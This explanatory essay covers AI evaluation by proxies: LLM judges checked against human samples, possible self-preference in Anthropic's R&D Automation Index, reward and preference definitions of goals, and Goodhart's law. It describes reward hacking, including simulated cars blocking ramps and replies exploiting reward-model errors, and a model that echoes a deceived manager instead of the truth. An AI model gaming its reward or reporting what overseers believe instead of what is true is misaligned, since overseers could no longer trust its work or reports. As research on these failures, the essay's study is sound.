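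Some tasks avoid the problem because an answer is easier to check than to find. It is hard to find the two prime factors of a large number but easy to multiply them, so a weak model with a calculator can check a much stronger model's answer. The multiplication is also new evidence, because its result doesn't depend on either model's opinion. Developers can sometimes design a test so that its answers are easy to check. The design company Canva has a model invent a document and then write the search that someone looking for it might type, so the right result is known from the start. Canva also checks improvements found this way in experiments with real users, who may search differently. There is no such check for whether a reply was kind or a legal argument was persuasive.

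The most general remedy is to have people check a random sample of the model's labels. *The Measurement Revolution* (Dell and Rambachan, 2026), a review for economists, explains that such a sample lets researchers draw valid conclusions even from badly biased labels. They don't need to know why the model makes mistakes, because they can estimate the effect of those mistakes from the sample.

Suppose people check 200 of the two-option questions in the earlier example. They find 40 wrong answers from the copy that the judge had marked right, so the copy's score falls by 20 points, from 100% to 80%. For the better system, they find 38 right answers that the judge had marked wrong and 2 wrong answers that it had marked right. That is a net gain of 36 out of 200, or 18 points, so the score rises from 77% to 95%. Each estimate would typically be off by about three points, which is easily small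 enough to rank the two systems correctly.

Many published evaluations don't give readers enough information to judge how reliable the grading was. Caban surveyed 55 papers on evaluating AI agents and found that 26 reported no measure of agreement between graders that corrects for chance. The correction matters because two judges who each approve 90% of answers at random will agree 82% of the time. Caban chose the papers to illustrate different kinds of failure, so the proportion may differ in the field as a whole.

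### When the people are wrong

Having people check a sample is better than using another copy of the judge, but people make mistakes too. Suppose they are right only 90% of the time on the two-option questions, and their errors are independent of the systems' errors. The copy would appear to be right 74% of the time and the better system 86%. Both figures are too low, but the ranking is correct. As with LLM judges, the worst errors are those that favour one of the systems.

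Hurried raters who accept confident wrong answers make errors of this kind. Chen and colleagues found another possible example in MT-Bench, a benchmark in which people choose the better of two chatbot answers. They trained a simple program on features such as an answer's length and formatting, but not its content. The program correctly predicted 67.4% of the human votes, compared with 50% for guessing. Chen and colleagues can't tell whether people prefer answers that look a certain way or good answers tend to look that way. Either way, a judge could agree with many of these votes without understanding the answers.

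People may also disagree about the concept itself. Chen and colleagues had planned to include edits that only added detail, such as a more precise description of something in the claim. In one batch of 46, one annotator thought 32 made the claim stronger, while the other two almost never thought so. The instructions hadn't said whether extra detail makes a claim stronger. The researchers dropped these edits because there was no agreed answer to test the judges against.

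People who check an AI judge should not see its verdicts first, because of *automation bias*, the tendency to defer to a machine. Dietz and colleagues cite experiments in which people who saw a model's answer tended to go along with it even when it was clearly wrong, and add that tired annotators often approve whatever they see. If annotators must see the verdicts, Dietz and colleagues suggest planting some wrong ones and rewarding those who catch them.

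### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

In September 2026, Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of the company's AI research its Claude models carry out. According to Anthropic, the share of this work that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic acknowledges that its own models made the ratings, which raises the possibility of self-preference because they were judging the importance of Claude's contributions.

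A constant bias can't explain the rise. The rating model credited Claude with leading less than 1% of the work in February, so if the same model and instructions were used in both months, a constant bias would account for less than 1% in August too. But the bias could have grown if the ratings relied on written plans and reports and Claude wrote more of them in August, since the model may then have been given more text of the kind it favours. A change of rating model between the two months could also have affected the result.

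Outsiders could investigate this by rating a random sample of each month's work without seeing the model's ratings. Suppose they examine 300 tasks from August, of which the model rated 78, or 26%, as led by Claude. They conclude that people led 24 of those 78, and that Claude led 9 of the others. The corrected total is 63, or 21%. If the February sample needed no correction, most of the reported rise would be real, but the rest would come from the model starting to overstate how often Claude led.

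Such a check would take skilled people's time, which may be scarce. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review had become a bottleneck at Anthropic by mid-2026. But a few hundred tasks would be enough for a useful estimate, and a judge model from another company could help find the cases that most need human attention.

The outsiders would also need to know what "leads" means. Suppose a researcher chooses a question, Claude designs and runs the experiments, and the researcher rejects two of Claude's three conclusions. One outsider might say Claude led the project, and another might say the researcher did. If they often disagree like this, Anthropic will need a clearer definition before anyone can say whether 26% is too high.

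## Defining a goal by reward, choice or approval

A developer has to decide before training a model what it should aim at, in a form that a program can calculate, whereas Anthropic and its critics can argue about what "leads" means after a project is over. The developer's task would be much easier if a goal were something measurable. Some computer scientists describe goals as rewards to maximise, and some economists describe what a person wants in terms of what she chooses. A third definition, suggested by chatbot training, is that a good result is one people approve of.

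### Goals as rewards

The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the *reward hypothesis* in 2004, according to Taha's *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*. The hypothesis is that having any goal or purpose amounts to maximising the total reward an agent can expect to receive. A reward is a single number the agent receives at each step. For example, a robot could receive −1 for every minute before it reaches the kitchen, so the quickest route has the highest total. Reward is not the same as pleasure, and Taha gives the example of an athlete who endures painful training to achieve something later.

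Whether the hypothesis is true depends on what counts as a goal. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, where a history is everything an agent observes and does. The preferences also cover gambles between histories. A *Markov reward* depends only on the agent's latest step. Bowling and colleagues prove that a Markov reward can represent the preferences exactly when they meet five conditions:

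- *Completeness*: of any two histories, the goal ranks one higher or ranks them equally.
- *Transitivity*: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- *Independence*: mixing two options with the same third option doesn't change which is better. Someone who prefers an apple to a banana should also prefer a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to one between a banana and chocolate.
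- *Continuity*: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- *Temporal γ-indifference*: adding the same first step to two histories multiplies the difference in value between them by a number γ between 0 and 1. The extra step can shrink a preference but can't reverse it.

If all five hold, the value of a history that starts with step *t* and continues with *h* is *u*(*t*·*h*) = *r*(*t*) + *γ*(*t*)*u*(*h*), where *r*(*t*) is the reward for the first step.

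The first four conditions are the usual ones for rational preferences, but people have goals that violate them. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, point out that completeness rules out values that can't be compared, which some philosophers think is true of happiness and justice. Ranking two things equally is different from being unable to rank them. If you like two jobs equally, a small pay rise in one should make you prefer it, but if you can't compare them, the rise may not.

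Bowling and colleagues show that a limit on average harm can violate independence. Suppose a delivery company wants to deliver as many parcels as possible while breaking no more than one a day on average. Its careful driver delivers 10 parcels a day and breaks none, and its fast driver delivers 20 and breaks two, so the company must choose the careful driver. If a coin toss decides each morning whether the van goes out, the careful driver averages five deliveries and no breakages, and the fast driver averages ten deliveries and one breakage. The fast driver is now within the limit, so the company prefers the fast driver instead.

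A defender of the hypothesis can say that the company should instead give each breakage a fixed penalty. If that penalty equals six lost deliveries, the careful driver is better with or without the coin toss. That may be good advice, but following it would mean changing the company's goal so that a reward can represent it.

### Tasks that no Markov reward can express

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) prove in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that no Markov reward can express certain tasks. They sometimes describe a task as a list of acceptable behaviours. A reward expresses such a task if every acceptable behaviour earns a higher total than every unacceptable one. In one example, an agent on a grid may move in any direction as long as it always moves in the same one. No Markov reward can express this task, because the agent's position doesn't show which way it moved before.

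In a smaller case, a security robot visits the front door and then the back door, and must lock exactly one of them. Let the rewards be *a* for locking the front door, *b* for leaving it open, *c* for locking the back door and *d* for leaving it open. The two acceptable behaviours earn *a* + *d* and *b* + *c*. Locking both doors earns *a* + *c*, and locking neither earns *b* + *d*. Each pair of totals sums to *a* + *b* + *c* + *d*, so no choice of rewards can make both acceptable behaviours earn more than both unacceptable ones.

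The task breaks the fifth condition, because leaving the back door open is right if the robot has locked the front door and wrong otherwise. We can fix this by having the robot remember what it did at the front door and letting the reward depend on that. More generally, Bowling and colleagues show that the first four conditions are enough if the reward can depend on the agent's whole history, although perhaps no real agent could remember or calculate that much. The proof by Abel and colleagues therefore applies only to the usual kind of reward.

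Another of their examples is harder to fix. Suppose the robot never goes into the cellar, but its owner wants a robot that would lock the cellar door if it did. No reward can favour a robot that would lock the door over one that would leave it open, because the two do the same things. Bowling and colleagues reply that a goal concerns what happens, so the owner has no real preference between the two robots. This seems right for the cellar door, but someone who hires a guard may care whether he would take a bribe, even if nobody ever offers one.

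### Representing a goal and being the goal

Defenders of reward often make a more modest claim. *Reward is enough*, by Silver and colleagues, holds that a wide variety of goals "can be represented by rewards", as quoted in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021). But even if every goal could be represented by some reward, a developer could still write down the wrong reward for her goal. Bowling and colleagues' proof starts with the preferences and constructs a reward to match, so someone who has only the reward can't use it to check whether the reward matches what she wanted.

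A reward that fits a system's behaviour is also too easy to find. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) notes that any fixed behaviour maximises a reward of +1 for each action that matches it and −1 for each that doesn't. A robot vacuum cleaner that keeps bumping into a corner therefore maximises a reward for bumping into that corner, but that reward doesn't tell us what its owner bought it to do.

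In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) compare rewards to words. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and doubling all the rewards leaves the goal unchanged, much as two different sentences can mean the same thing. In their view, the numbers get their meaning from the preferences they stand for.

Abel and colleagues make a similar distinction with a designer, Alice, and a learning agent, Bob. Alice has to decide what the task is and then how to express it to Bob, and they treat reward as a way of doing the second. They prove that for some tasks, Alice could find a suitable reward for each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. If the reward were the task, Alice would have to say she wanted something different whenever Bob moved to another environment.

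An experiment by Abel and colleagues shows how a sensible-looking reward can miss the task. An agent crosses a small grid that contains a flag and a fire, and 35% of the time it slips sideways. The usual reward is +1 for reaching the flag and −1 for entering the fire. Abel and colleagues chose a task with only two acceptable behaviours, both extremely cautious near the fire. Agents trained on the usual reward behaved slightly differently. A designer who wanted that much caution could say that the usual reward was wrong for her task, which would make no sense if the reward defined the task.

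*Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022) notes that researchers use "goal" both for maximising total reward and for accomplishments such as getting to the refrigerator. They can define "goal" as a technical term in the first sense, but then "the agent achieved its goal" means only that it collected a lot of reward, and somebody still has to check whether it reached the refrigerator. Whether a trained system wants its reward in any ordinary sense is a separate factual question.

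### Preferences as choices

Economists used to explain a shopper's choices by saying that she buys whatever gives her the most satisfaction, or *utility*, which nobody could measure directly. In 1938, Paul Samuelson complained that economic theory still showed traces of utility even though economists claimed to have given it up. He proposed starting from what people buy instead.

Suppose a shopper buys four apples and a loaf when she could have bought two apples and two loaves for the same money. According to Samuelson's theory of *revealed preference*, her choice reveals that she prefers the first basket. To be consistent, she must not buy the second basket on another day when she could afford the first. *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* explains how this reverses the older theory, which used preferences to explain choices. In Samuelson's theory, a preference ordering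 is only a way of representing choices.

Defining a shopper's preferences by what she chooses may be all an economist needs to predict what happens when bread gets more expensive. The definition causes problems when "preference" also describes what is good for her. In a passage from "Rational Fools" (1977), quoted in *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006), the economist Amartya Sen objects that a single ordering has to stand for a person's interests, her welfare, her idea of what she should do and what she actually does, and asks, "Can one preference ordering do all these things?"

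People don't always choose what would make them happiest. A nurse may stay after her shift because a patient is frightened and she thinks she ought to, even though she would be happier at home. Choices can also come from habit, as when someone drives to his old office on the first day of a new job, or from error, as when he puts salt in his coffee instead of sugar. Defining preference by choice would count these habits and errors as preferences.

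Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argues that we can't tell whether choices are consistent without looking at something besides the choices, such as a person's values. For example, a polite guest takes a slice of cake when two are left but refuses the last one. She seems to prefer cake to no cake and also no cake to cake. An economist can remove the conflict by treating "the last slice" as a different option, but has to know about manners to do so.

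*Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics* defends inferring people's desires from their actions. Critics called this circular because we know about the desires only through the actions they are supposed to explain. The paper's reply is that every human action has some desire behind it, so we can use the action to find out which one. But even if a nurse who stays at work must have some desire to stay, her staying doesn't tell us whether she stayed out of affection, duty or fear of her manager.

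### The same behaviour from opposite preferences

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a more general result. They describe a person by a reward function *R*, which stands for what she wants, and a *planner* *p*, which turns her wants into behaviour and includes all her biases. Other people can observe only the resulting behaviour, *p*(*R*). If a woman makes tea every morning and never coffee, at least three descriptions fit:

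| What she wants | How she chooses | What she makes |
|---|---|---|
| Tea +1, coffee −1 | Picks the option with the highest reward | Tea |
| Tea −1, coffee +1 | Picks the option with the lowest reward | Tea |
| Tea 0, coffee 0 | Makes tea whatever the rewards are | Tea |

In the second row she hates tea and is perfectly bad at getting what she wants. We can build a description like this for anybody. Let −*p* be the planner that treats every reward as its opposite, so that −*p*(*R*) = *p*(−*R*). If we also reverse the reward, we get −*p*(−*R*) = *p*(*R*), which is the behaviour we started with. Watching her for longer can't show which description is right, because both predict the same behaviour in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows what she would do in all of them.

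Preferring the simplest description gives us little reason to reject the second row, even though it seems absurd. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. Reversing both the wants and the planner takes little more than two minus signs, so the second row is about as simple as the first.

Descriptions like the third row are among the simplest because they contain almost nothing beyond the information needed to reproduce her behaviour, which every description must include. A description we would find believable also has to separate her wants from her biases. It might say how far an irrelevant number can change what she will pay for chocolate, and why the effect is weaker for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann expect such descriptions to be longer, and they give arguments for this but no proof. The results also assume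 an ordinary programming language, since someone could design one that makes any chosen description short.

An assistant that accepted the second row would bring the woman coffee every morning and count that as helping her. Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a theorem to show how badly an assistant could do if it assumes nothing about how rational she is. Whatever it does, she might have wants for which its result falls short of the best possible one by at least half the largest shortfall any assistant could have.

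Asking a woman what she wants doesn't by itself establish what she wants, because her answer is more behaviour. If she hated tea but always acted against her own wants, she would say she loved it. We don't take this possibility seriously because we assume people are fairly good at getting what they want and usually mean what they say. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions* and think people must share many of them, since we often agree about when somebody is making a mistake. The assumptions may well be true, but we can't infer them from behaviour alone.

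A strict follower of Samuelson could answer that all three rows describe the same preference, because "preference" just means a pattern of choices. This avoids the problem, but it also removes the reason to satisfy someone's preferences. An assistant that used this definition would hand the man the salt again tomorrow. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that revealed preference is often a good approximation, but point out that someone who fails to reach a goal he could have reached didn't necessarily want to fail.

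### Goodness as approval

To try to avoid guessing what people want, a developer could show them results and ask whether they approve. Ratings of chatbot answers work this way. Someone could go further and define a good result as one that people approve of.

In many societies, most free people once approved of slavery. If "good" means what most people approve of, the first abolitionists were wrong to call slavery bad, and they became right only when enough people agreed with them. They would have said that they had been right all along and that everyone else had come to see it. If "good" instead means "approved of by the speaker's own society at the time", the abolitionists misunderstood the word, since nobody disputed that their society approved of slavery.

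People's approval also depends on more than the immediate result. Abel and colleagues cite research showing that the rewards people give a learner tend to depend on its overall behaviour, not only on its current situation. A dog trainer might praise a clumsy sit in the first week and ignore the same sit six months later. If her approval defined a good sit, the same sit would have become worse over those months. More likely, she was encouraging progress towards something she already had in mind.

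### Answering honestly and predicting an answer

Someone could define truth the same way, as the answer a person would give to a question. Suppose a company trains a model to answer questions about its warehouse, and rewards it whenever its answer matches the manager's. One night a thief breaks in and replaces the camera footage with a recording of an empty room. The manager watches the recording and concludes that nobody came in. A model that predicts the manager's answer will also say that nobody came in, even if it has noticed the switch and the honest answer would be that somebody did.

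If the manager was right about every question used in training, both models earned full marks, so the company can't tell from their scores which kind it has. If truth is defined as whatever the manager would answer, then the second model is right and there was no burglary, even though the stock is missing.

The definition also misdescribes what the manager is doing. She watches the footage to find out whether anybody came in. If "somebody came in" meant "I would answer that somebody came in", she would be trying to predict her own answer, and any answer she gave would be correct.

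We could instead define the true answer as the one she would give if she were fully informed, but this would be circular, because being informed means believing what is true. She would give the right answer if informed, since she would know that the thief had switched the footage.

### Informed and unmanipulated people

The same improvement looks more promising for goodness. A good result is then one that people would approve of if they were informed and not manipulated. This definition isn't obviously circular, because a patient can be informed about an operation without already knowing whether it would be good for her.

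Nobody can know everything, so the definition has to specify which facts the patient needs. She should know the risks of the operation but needn't know how many tiles are on the operating theatre wall, presumably because only the risks bear on whether the operation is good for her. Choosing the facts therefore requires some idea of what is good for her.

The word "unmanipulated" causes more trouble, because it can make the definition circular. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that an AI system manipulates a person when it pushes her into situations where she acts very badly by the standard of her own reward function. This definition is sensible if we already know her reward function. But if we define her reward function as what she would approve of when unmanipulated, we can't find it out without first recognising manipulation, which requires knowing her reward function.

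Manipulation seems hard to define without mentioning values. If we define it as lying to someone, drugging her or rushing her, a program might be able to check some of this, but a salesman could pass the check by telling a customer only true things, chosen to frighten her. If we add frightening people to the definition, it also covers a doctor who shows a smoker a photograph of a diseased lung. Many people would say that the doctor is informing the smoker and the salesman is manipulating his customer. The difference seems to be whether the fear helps a person see what matters, which is a judgement about value.

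Informed and unmanipulated people might also disagree. Two friends could read the same honest arguments about eating meat in different orders and reach opposite conclusions, because each judged the later arguments in light of the earlier ones. The definition then gives two answers, unless we add a rule for the right reading order. Critics have made this objection to *coherent extrapolated volition*, the proposal that an AI system should do what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought for longer.

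A defender can accept all this and reply that the definition is still informative, even though it was never meant to be *reductive*, that is, to explain value entirely in terms of something else. Suppose a surgeon falsely tells a patient that her scan shows a tumour, and she agrees to an operation. We know that her consent counts for little without first knowing whether the operation would be good for her. The idealised definition can explain why, unlike a definition based on actual approval.

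It is reasonable to define the goal as what people would approve of if they were informed and unmanipulated, but the developer wanted a goal that a program could calculate, and this definition doesn't provide one. Someone still has to choose a test for whether people are informed and unmanipulated, and that test will be another proxy. The definition can help the developer choose the test. For example, if a rater approves a chatbot's answer without noticing that its link is dead, the developer can ask the rater to click the link and rate the answer again. If the rating drops, the developer has good reason to trust the second rating more than the first.

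## What optimisation does to a proxy

A developer can improve her proxy by making raters click every link before they approve an answer. A chatbot trained on the new ratings will probably write fewer dead links, but it may start linking to real pages that don't support what it says, because training also favours bad answers that the raters mistakenly approve. How much harm this does depends on the kind of mistakes the raters still make and how hard the developer optimises.

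### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The more familiar version of *Goodhart's law* is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four ways this can happen:

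- *Regressional*: the proxy reflects the target property plus some error, so the top scorer is usually lucky as well as good. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Tall people tend to be better at basketball, but the tallest person available is rarely the best player.
- *Extremal*: the proxy goes with the property over the usual range but not outside it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, suggest that longer answers might always be better among the examples used to train a reward model. A chatbot trained on its scores could then write answers far longer than any of those examples.
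- *Causal*: the proxy and the property go together only because something else affects both. Informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer doesn't make it more informative.
- *Adversarial*: someone with other aims manipulates the proxy. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, mention universities that reject their best-qualified applicants in order to look more selective.

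*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the regressional kind is beside the point of Goodhart's law, because some loss is unavoidable with only an imperfect proxy. That is fair, since choosing the tallest player may still be the best option with only a tape measure. But this loss is easy to calculate, and the calculation shows what the other mechanisms add.

### Picking the best of a thousand

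Suppose a developer has 1,000 answers to a question. Each has a true value *V*, but she sees only a proxy score, *P* = *V* + *X*, where *X* is an error unrelated to *V*. Both *V* and *X* follow the standard normal distribution, a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. She picks the answer with the highest score.

1. The variances of *V* and *X* add up, so the scores have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41.
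2. The highest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution is about 3.24 on average. The highest score is therefore about 1.41 × 3.24, or 4.6.
3. Values and errors vary equally, so on average each contributes half of any given score. The winning answer has an expected value of about 2.3.
4. The best of the 1,000 answers has a value of about 3.2 on average, but the developer usually can't tell which one it is.

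If she treats the score as the value, she will think the answer is twice as good as it is. She has still done much better than by picking at random, which gives an expected value of 0. The same calculation works for other numbers of answers:

| Answers to choose from | Score of the winner | Expected value of the winner | Value of the best answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
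| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

With this kind of error, looking at more answers always helps, although the score increasingly exaggerates the gain. *Embedded Agency* calls this the easiest mechanism to beat because you can "just use Bayes", which here means halving every score. Halving the scores corrects the developer's estimate but leaves the answers in the same order, so she still picks the same one. To pick a better one, she needs a better proxy. Halving the standard deviation of the errors would raise the expected value of the winner among 1,000 answers from 2.3 to 2.9.

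### When errors can be huge

Now suppose one of the 1,000 answers happens to contain a string that makes the scoring program add 20 points. That answer will almost certainly get the highest score. Because the string is unrelated to quality, the answer's expected value is 0, so this single error removes the whole benefit of choosing by score.

A developer could fix one such fault. The problem is worse if the errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the chance of an error larger than *x* shrinks more slowly than any exponential as *x* grows. Wealth, unlike height, is often distributed this way. The developer will keep finding some error far larger than everything else, no matter how many answers she looks at.

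If values and errors both follow a standard normal distribution, an answer with a score of 10 is about 70 billion times as likely to have a value of 5 and an error of 5 as a value of 0 and an error of 10. The comparison reverses if large errors become rarer only in proportion to the cube of their size. An error of 10 is then an eighth as likely as an error of 5, while a value of 0 is still about 270,000 times as likely as a value of 5. An answer with a score of 10 is therefore about 34,000 times as likely to be worthless with an error of 10 as to have a value of 5 and an error of 5.

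Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general version of this in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They assume that value and error are independent, that the error is heavy-tailed in a slightly stronger sense than usual, and that extreme values are sufficiently rarer than extreme errors. Under these assumptions, if we keep only the options that score above a threshold and raise that threshold without limit, their average value falls back to the average for all options. If extreme errors are instead very rare, as with the normal distribution, and value has no upper limit, the average value of the remaining options rises without limit.

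Developers often try to limit errors by penalising a model for moving away from the one they started with. They usually measure the distance by the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. To calculate it, they divide each reply's probability after training by its probability before, take the logarithm, and average the results over the replies the trained model gives.

Kwa and colleagues prove that when rewards are heavy-tailed, a model can reach any average reward with a KL divergence as close to zero as we like. Suppose the original model gives a certain faulty reply once in a million times, and the reward model mistakenly scores it at 100,000. If training raises its frequency to once in a thousand, the average reward goes up by about 100. The KL divergence is only about 0.006, compared with 0.19 for writing two replies each time and keeping the higher-scoring one. The KL penalty is tiny because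 99.9% of the replies are unchanged, which is also why the model is no more useful.

The theorem shows that such a model exists but not that training would produce it. Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers). The rewards were mostly close to normally distributed, although one test was ambiguous. The researchers then searched for text with unusually high rewards and found only small gains, in text that the original model would almost never write. These models were small, and later reward sources could behave differently. A developer can also rule out this failure by capping the reward.

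Errors that are independent of an option's true value can make optimising a proxy useless, but on average they can't make the result worse than a random pick, because raising an option's value never lowers its chance of being chosen. More optimisation can still lose a gain that a smaller amount had achieved. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call the law weak when over-optimising is useless and strong when it is harmful, and prove that which one applies depends on how common extreme discrepancies are between goal and measure. Optimisation does worse than a random pick on average only when the errors are linked to value, so that whatever raises the score tends to do damage.

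### Leaving something out

Errors of that kind arise when a proxy omits something that competes with what it includes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, use the example of a website that recommends content. Its designers value the sum of four things: advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. Users' attention is limited, so in the model the squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality.

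Suppose the site starts with a lot of diversity and well-being but little revenue or engagement, and a program then maximises the proxy:

| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | Total value to the designers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the designers benefit because revenue and engagement are scarce. After the second row, the proxy keeps rising while the total falls, and the site ends up worse than it began. Designers who looked only at the early results would have had good reason to trust the proxy.

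Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this happens for any proxy that omits at least one attribute. They assume that people want more of every attribute, that increasing any attribute uses up a limited resource, and that going far enough in any direction is either impossible or bad overall. If an omitted attribute can also fall low enough, fully optimising the proxy eventually pushes the total below any given level. In the table, the total stops at 14.1 only because diversity and well-being can't go below zero.

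These assumptions fit a website competing for attention better than a program that sorts a list, whose designers may not care about anything that correct sorting would use up. We also can't tell from the theorem how soon the decline begins. The website's designers could avoid the decline by stopping at the second row or changing the proxy there. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that regularly switching the proxy to the attributes people currently care about most guarantees improvement for a while, provided that the program doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to react.

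### Which proxies are safe to maximise?

Skalse and colleagues ask when optimising a proxy can never do harm. A *policy* is a rule that specifies how likely a system is to take each action in each situation. They call two rewards *hackable* if one policy scores higher on the first reward while another policy scores higher on the second. If no such pair of policies exists, switching to a policy that scores higher on the proxy never lowers the true reward.

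Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and earns one point of true reward for each room it cleans. Its proxy reward counts only the attic and the bedroom. As long as the robot does the same thing every day, these rewards are unhackable, because no set of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. If the proxy counted only the attic, they would be hackable, because cleaning just the attic would score higher on the proxy than cleaning the other two rooms, but lower on the true reward.

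The two rewards become hackable if the robot can act at random. A robot that always cleans only the kitchen scores 0 on the two-room proxy and 1 on the true reward. Another robot rolls a die each morning, cleans the whole house on a six and otherwise does nothing. It averages 0.33 on the proxy and 0.5 on the true reward, so it does better than the first robot on the proxy but worse on the true reward.

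Skalse and colleagues prove that this always happens in environments with finitely many situations and actions, when rewards depend only on the current situation and action. Over all policies, including random ones, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy in the same order or one of them ranks all policies equally. The reason is roughly the same as in the die example. If the rewards disagree about how good some policy is, compared with the best and the worst, a suitable random mixture of the best and the worst will beat it on one reward and lose to it on the other. The result still holds if we consider only policies that do nearly as well as possible on the proxy, but for any finite list of policies, some useful unhackable proxy always exists.

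This result is much weaker than a proof that every realistic proxy fails, because two rewards count as hackable even if no training process would ever move between the two policies in question. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict", and point out that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way. The reward for washing dishes still counts as hackable, because solving climate change would earn less of it and do more good. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies the same definition to only two policies, the one that maximises the proxy and a reference policy, and for that pair it can prove that a repaired proxy is unhackable.

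*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines both proxies and reward hacking relative to a reference policy. Under its definitions, a reward is a proxy only if it correlates positively with the true reward across the situations and actions that the reference policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. The correlation requirement excludes measures that nobody had reason to use, such as the true reward multiplied by −1. The comparison with the reference policy sets a threshold for hacking, so a system that improves less than its developers hoped hasn't necessarily hacked its reward.

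Their main example is a simulation in which a few self-driving cars share a road with human drivers. The true reward is a short total commute, and the proxy is average speed. When people drive normally, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. Cars trained to maximise average speed learned to block the motorway's entrance ramps. Traffic on the motorway then moved quickly, while the drivers stuck on the ramps never arrived. Human drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp indefinitely, so the correlation in their driving did not show that this could happen.

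The definition leads to a guarantee. Let *r* be the correlation under the reference policy, and measure the gain in each reward in standard deviations. Let *D* be a measure of how far the new policy's situations and actions depart from those of the reference policy. (It is the chi-squared divergence, which grows much faster than KL divergence when a policy does things that the reference policy almost never does.) Then:

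true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − *r*²) × *D*)) / *r*

If *r* is 0.8, the proxy gain is 1 and *D* is 1, the true gain is at least (1 − 0.6) / 0.8, or 0.5. If the same proxy gain required a *D* of 4, the true value could fall by as much as 0.25. So the correlation alone doesn't make a proxy safe, and a developer also has to know how far the system has moved from the conditions in which the correlation was measured.

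### Measuring the rise and fall

Researchers knew many examples of Goodhart's law in AI before 2022, but they had rarely measured it carefully, because doing so takes a very large number of human ratings. Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters and called its scores the "gold" reward. They used this model to pick the better reply in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on most of these choices to serve as proxies.

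They optimised each proxy in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, and the other was *best-of-n* selection, in which a language model writes *n* replies and the developer keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With both methods, the gold reward usually rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

Gao and colleagues described the gold reward, *R*, by two formulas. The distance *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and α and β are constants that depend on the proxy:

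- Best-of-*n*: *R* = *d*(α − β*d*)
- Reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(α − β log *d*)

In the first formula, the gold reward peaks at *d* = α/2β and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. In the second, it falls more slowly and returns to its starting value at about 2.7 times the peak distance. The researchers found the best-of-*n* formula using values of *n* up to 1,000, then used it to correctly predict results up to *n* = 60,000.

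Larger reward models and more data raised the peak gold reward, but fewer than about 2,000 comparisons gave little gain. A larger language model did not overoptimise more than a smaller one, although the comparison covered only two sizes. A KL penalty had about the same effect on the gold reward as stopping training early.

In the example of the thousand answers, the expected value always rises with the score, so ordinary random error can't explain the falling part of these curves. Gao and colleagues think the main cause is the extremal mechanism, in which the language model writes replies unlike any the proxy learned from. They consider the models too weak for the adversarial mechanism and warn that the formulas might no longer hold once models can deliberately manipulate a proxy.

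No human rated the answers behind these curves. Gao and colleagues defined the large model's score, the gold reward, as the true reward, and the small models had to predict the large model's choices. Because the researchers could check exactly where the small models failed, the experiment shows what happens when someone optimises a learned copy of a standard. But it can't show that people would like the later answers less, or that the gold reward peaks where people's approval does. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup leaves out the gap between the labels and what people want.

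Laidlaw and colleagues also used a large reward model as the "true" reward in a chatbot experiment. They did not train a chatbot directly on it because they had found that it too could be hacked with enough optimisation, so its score was also a proxy.

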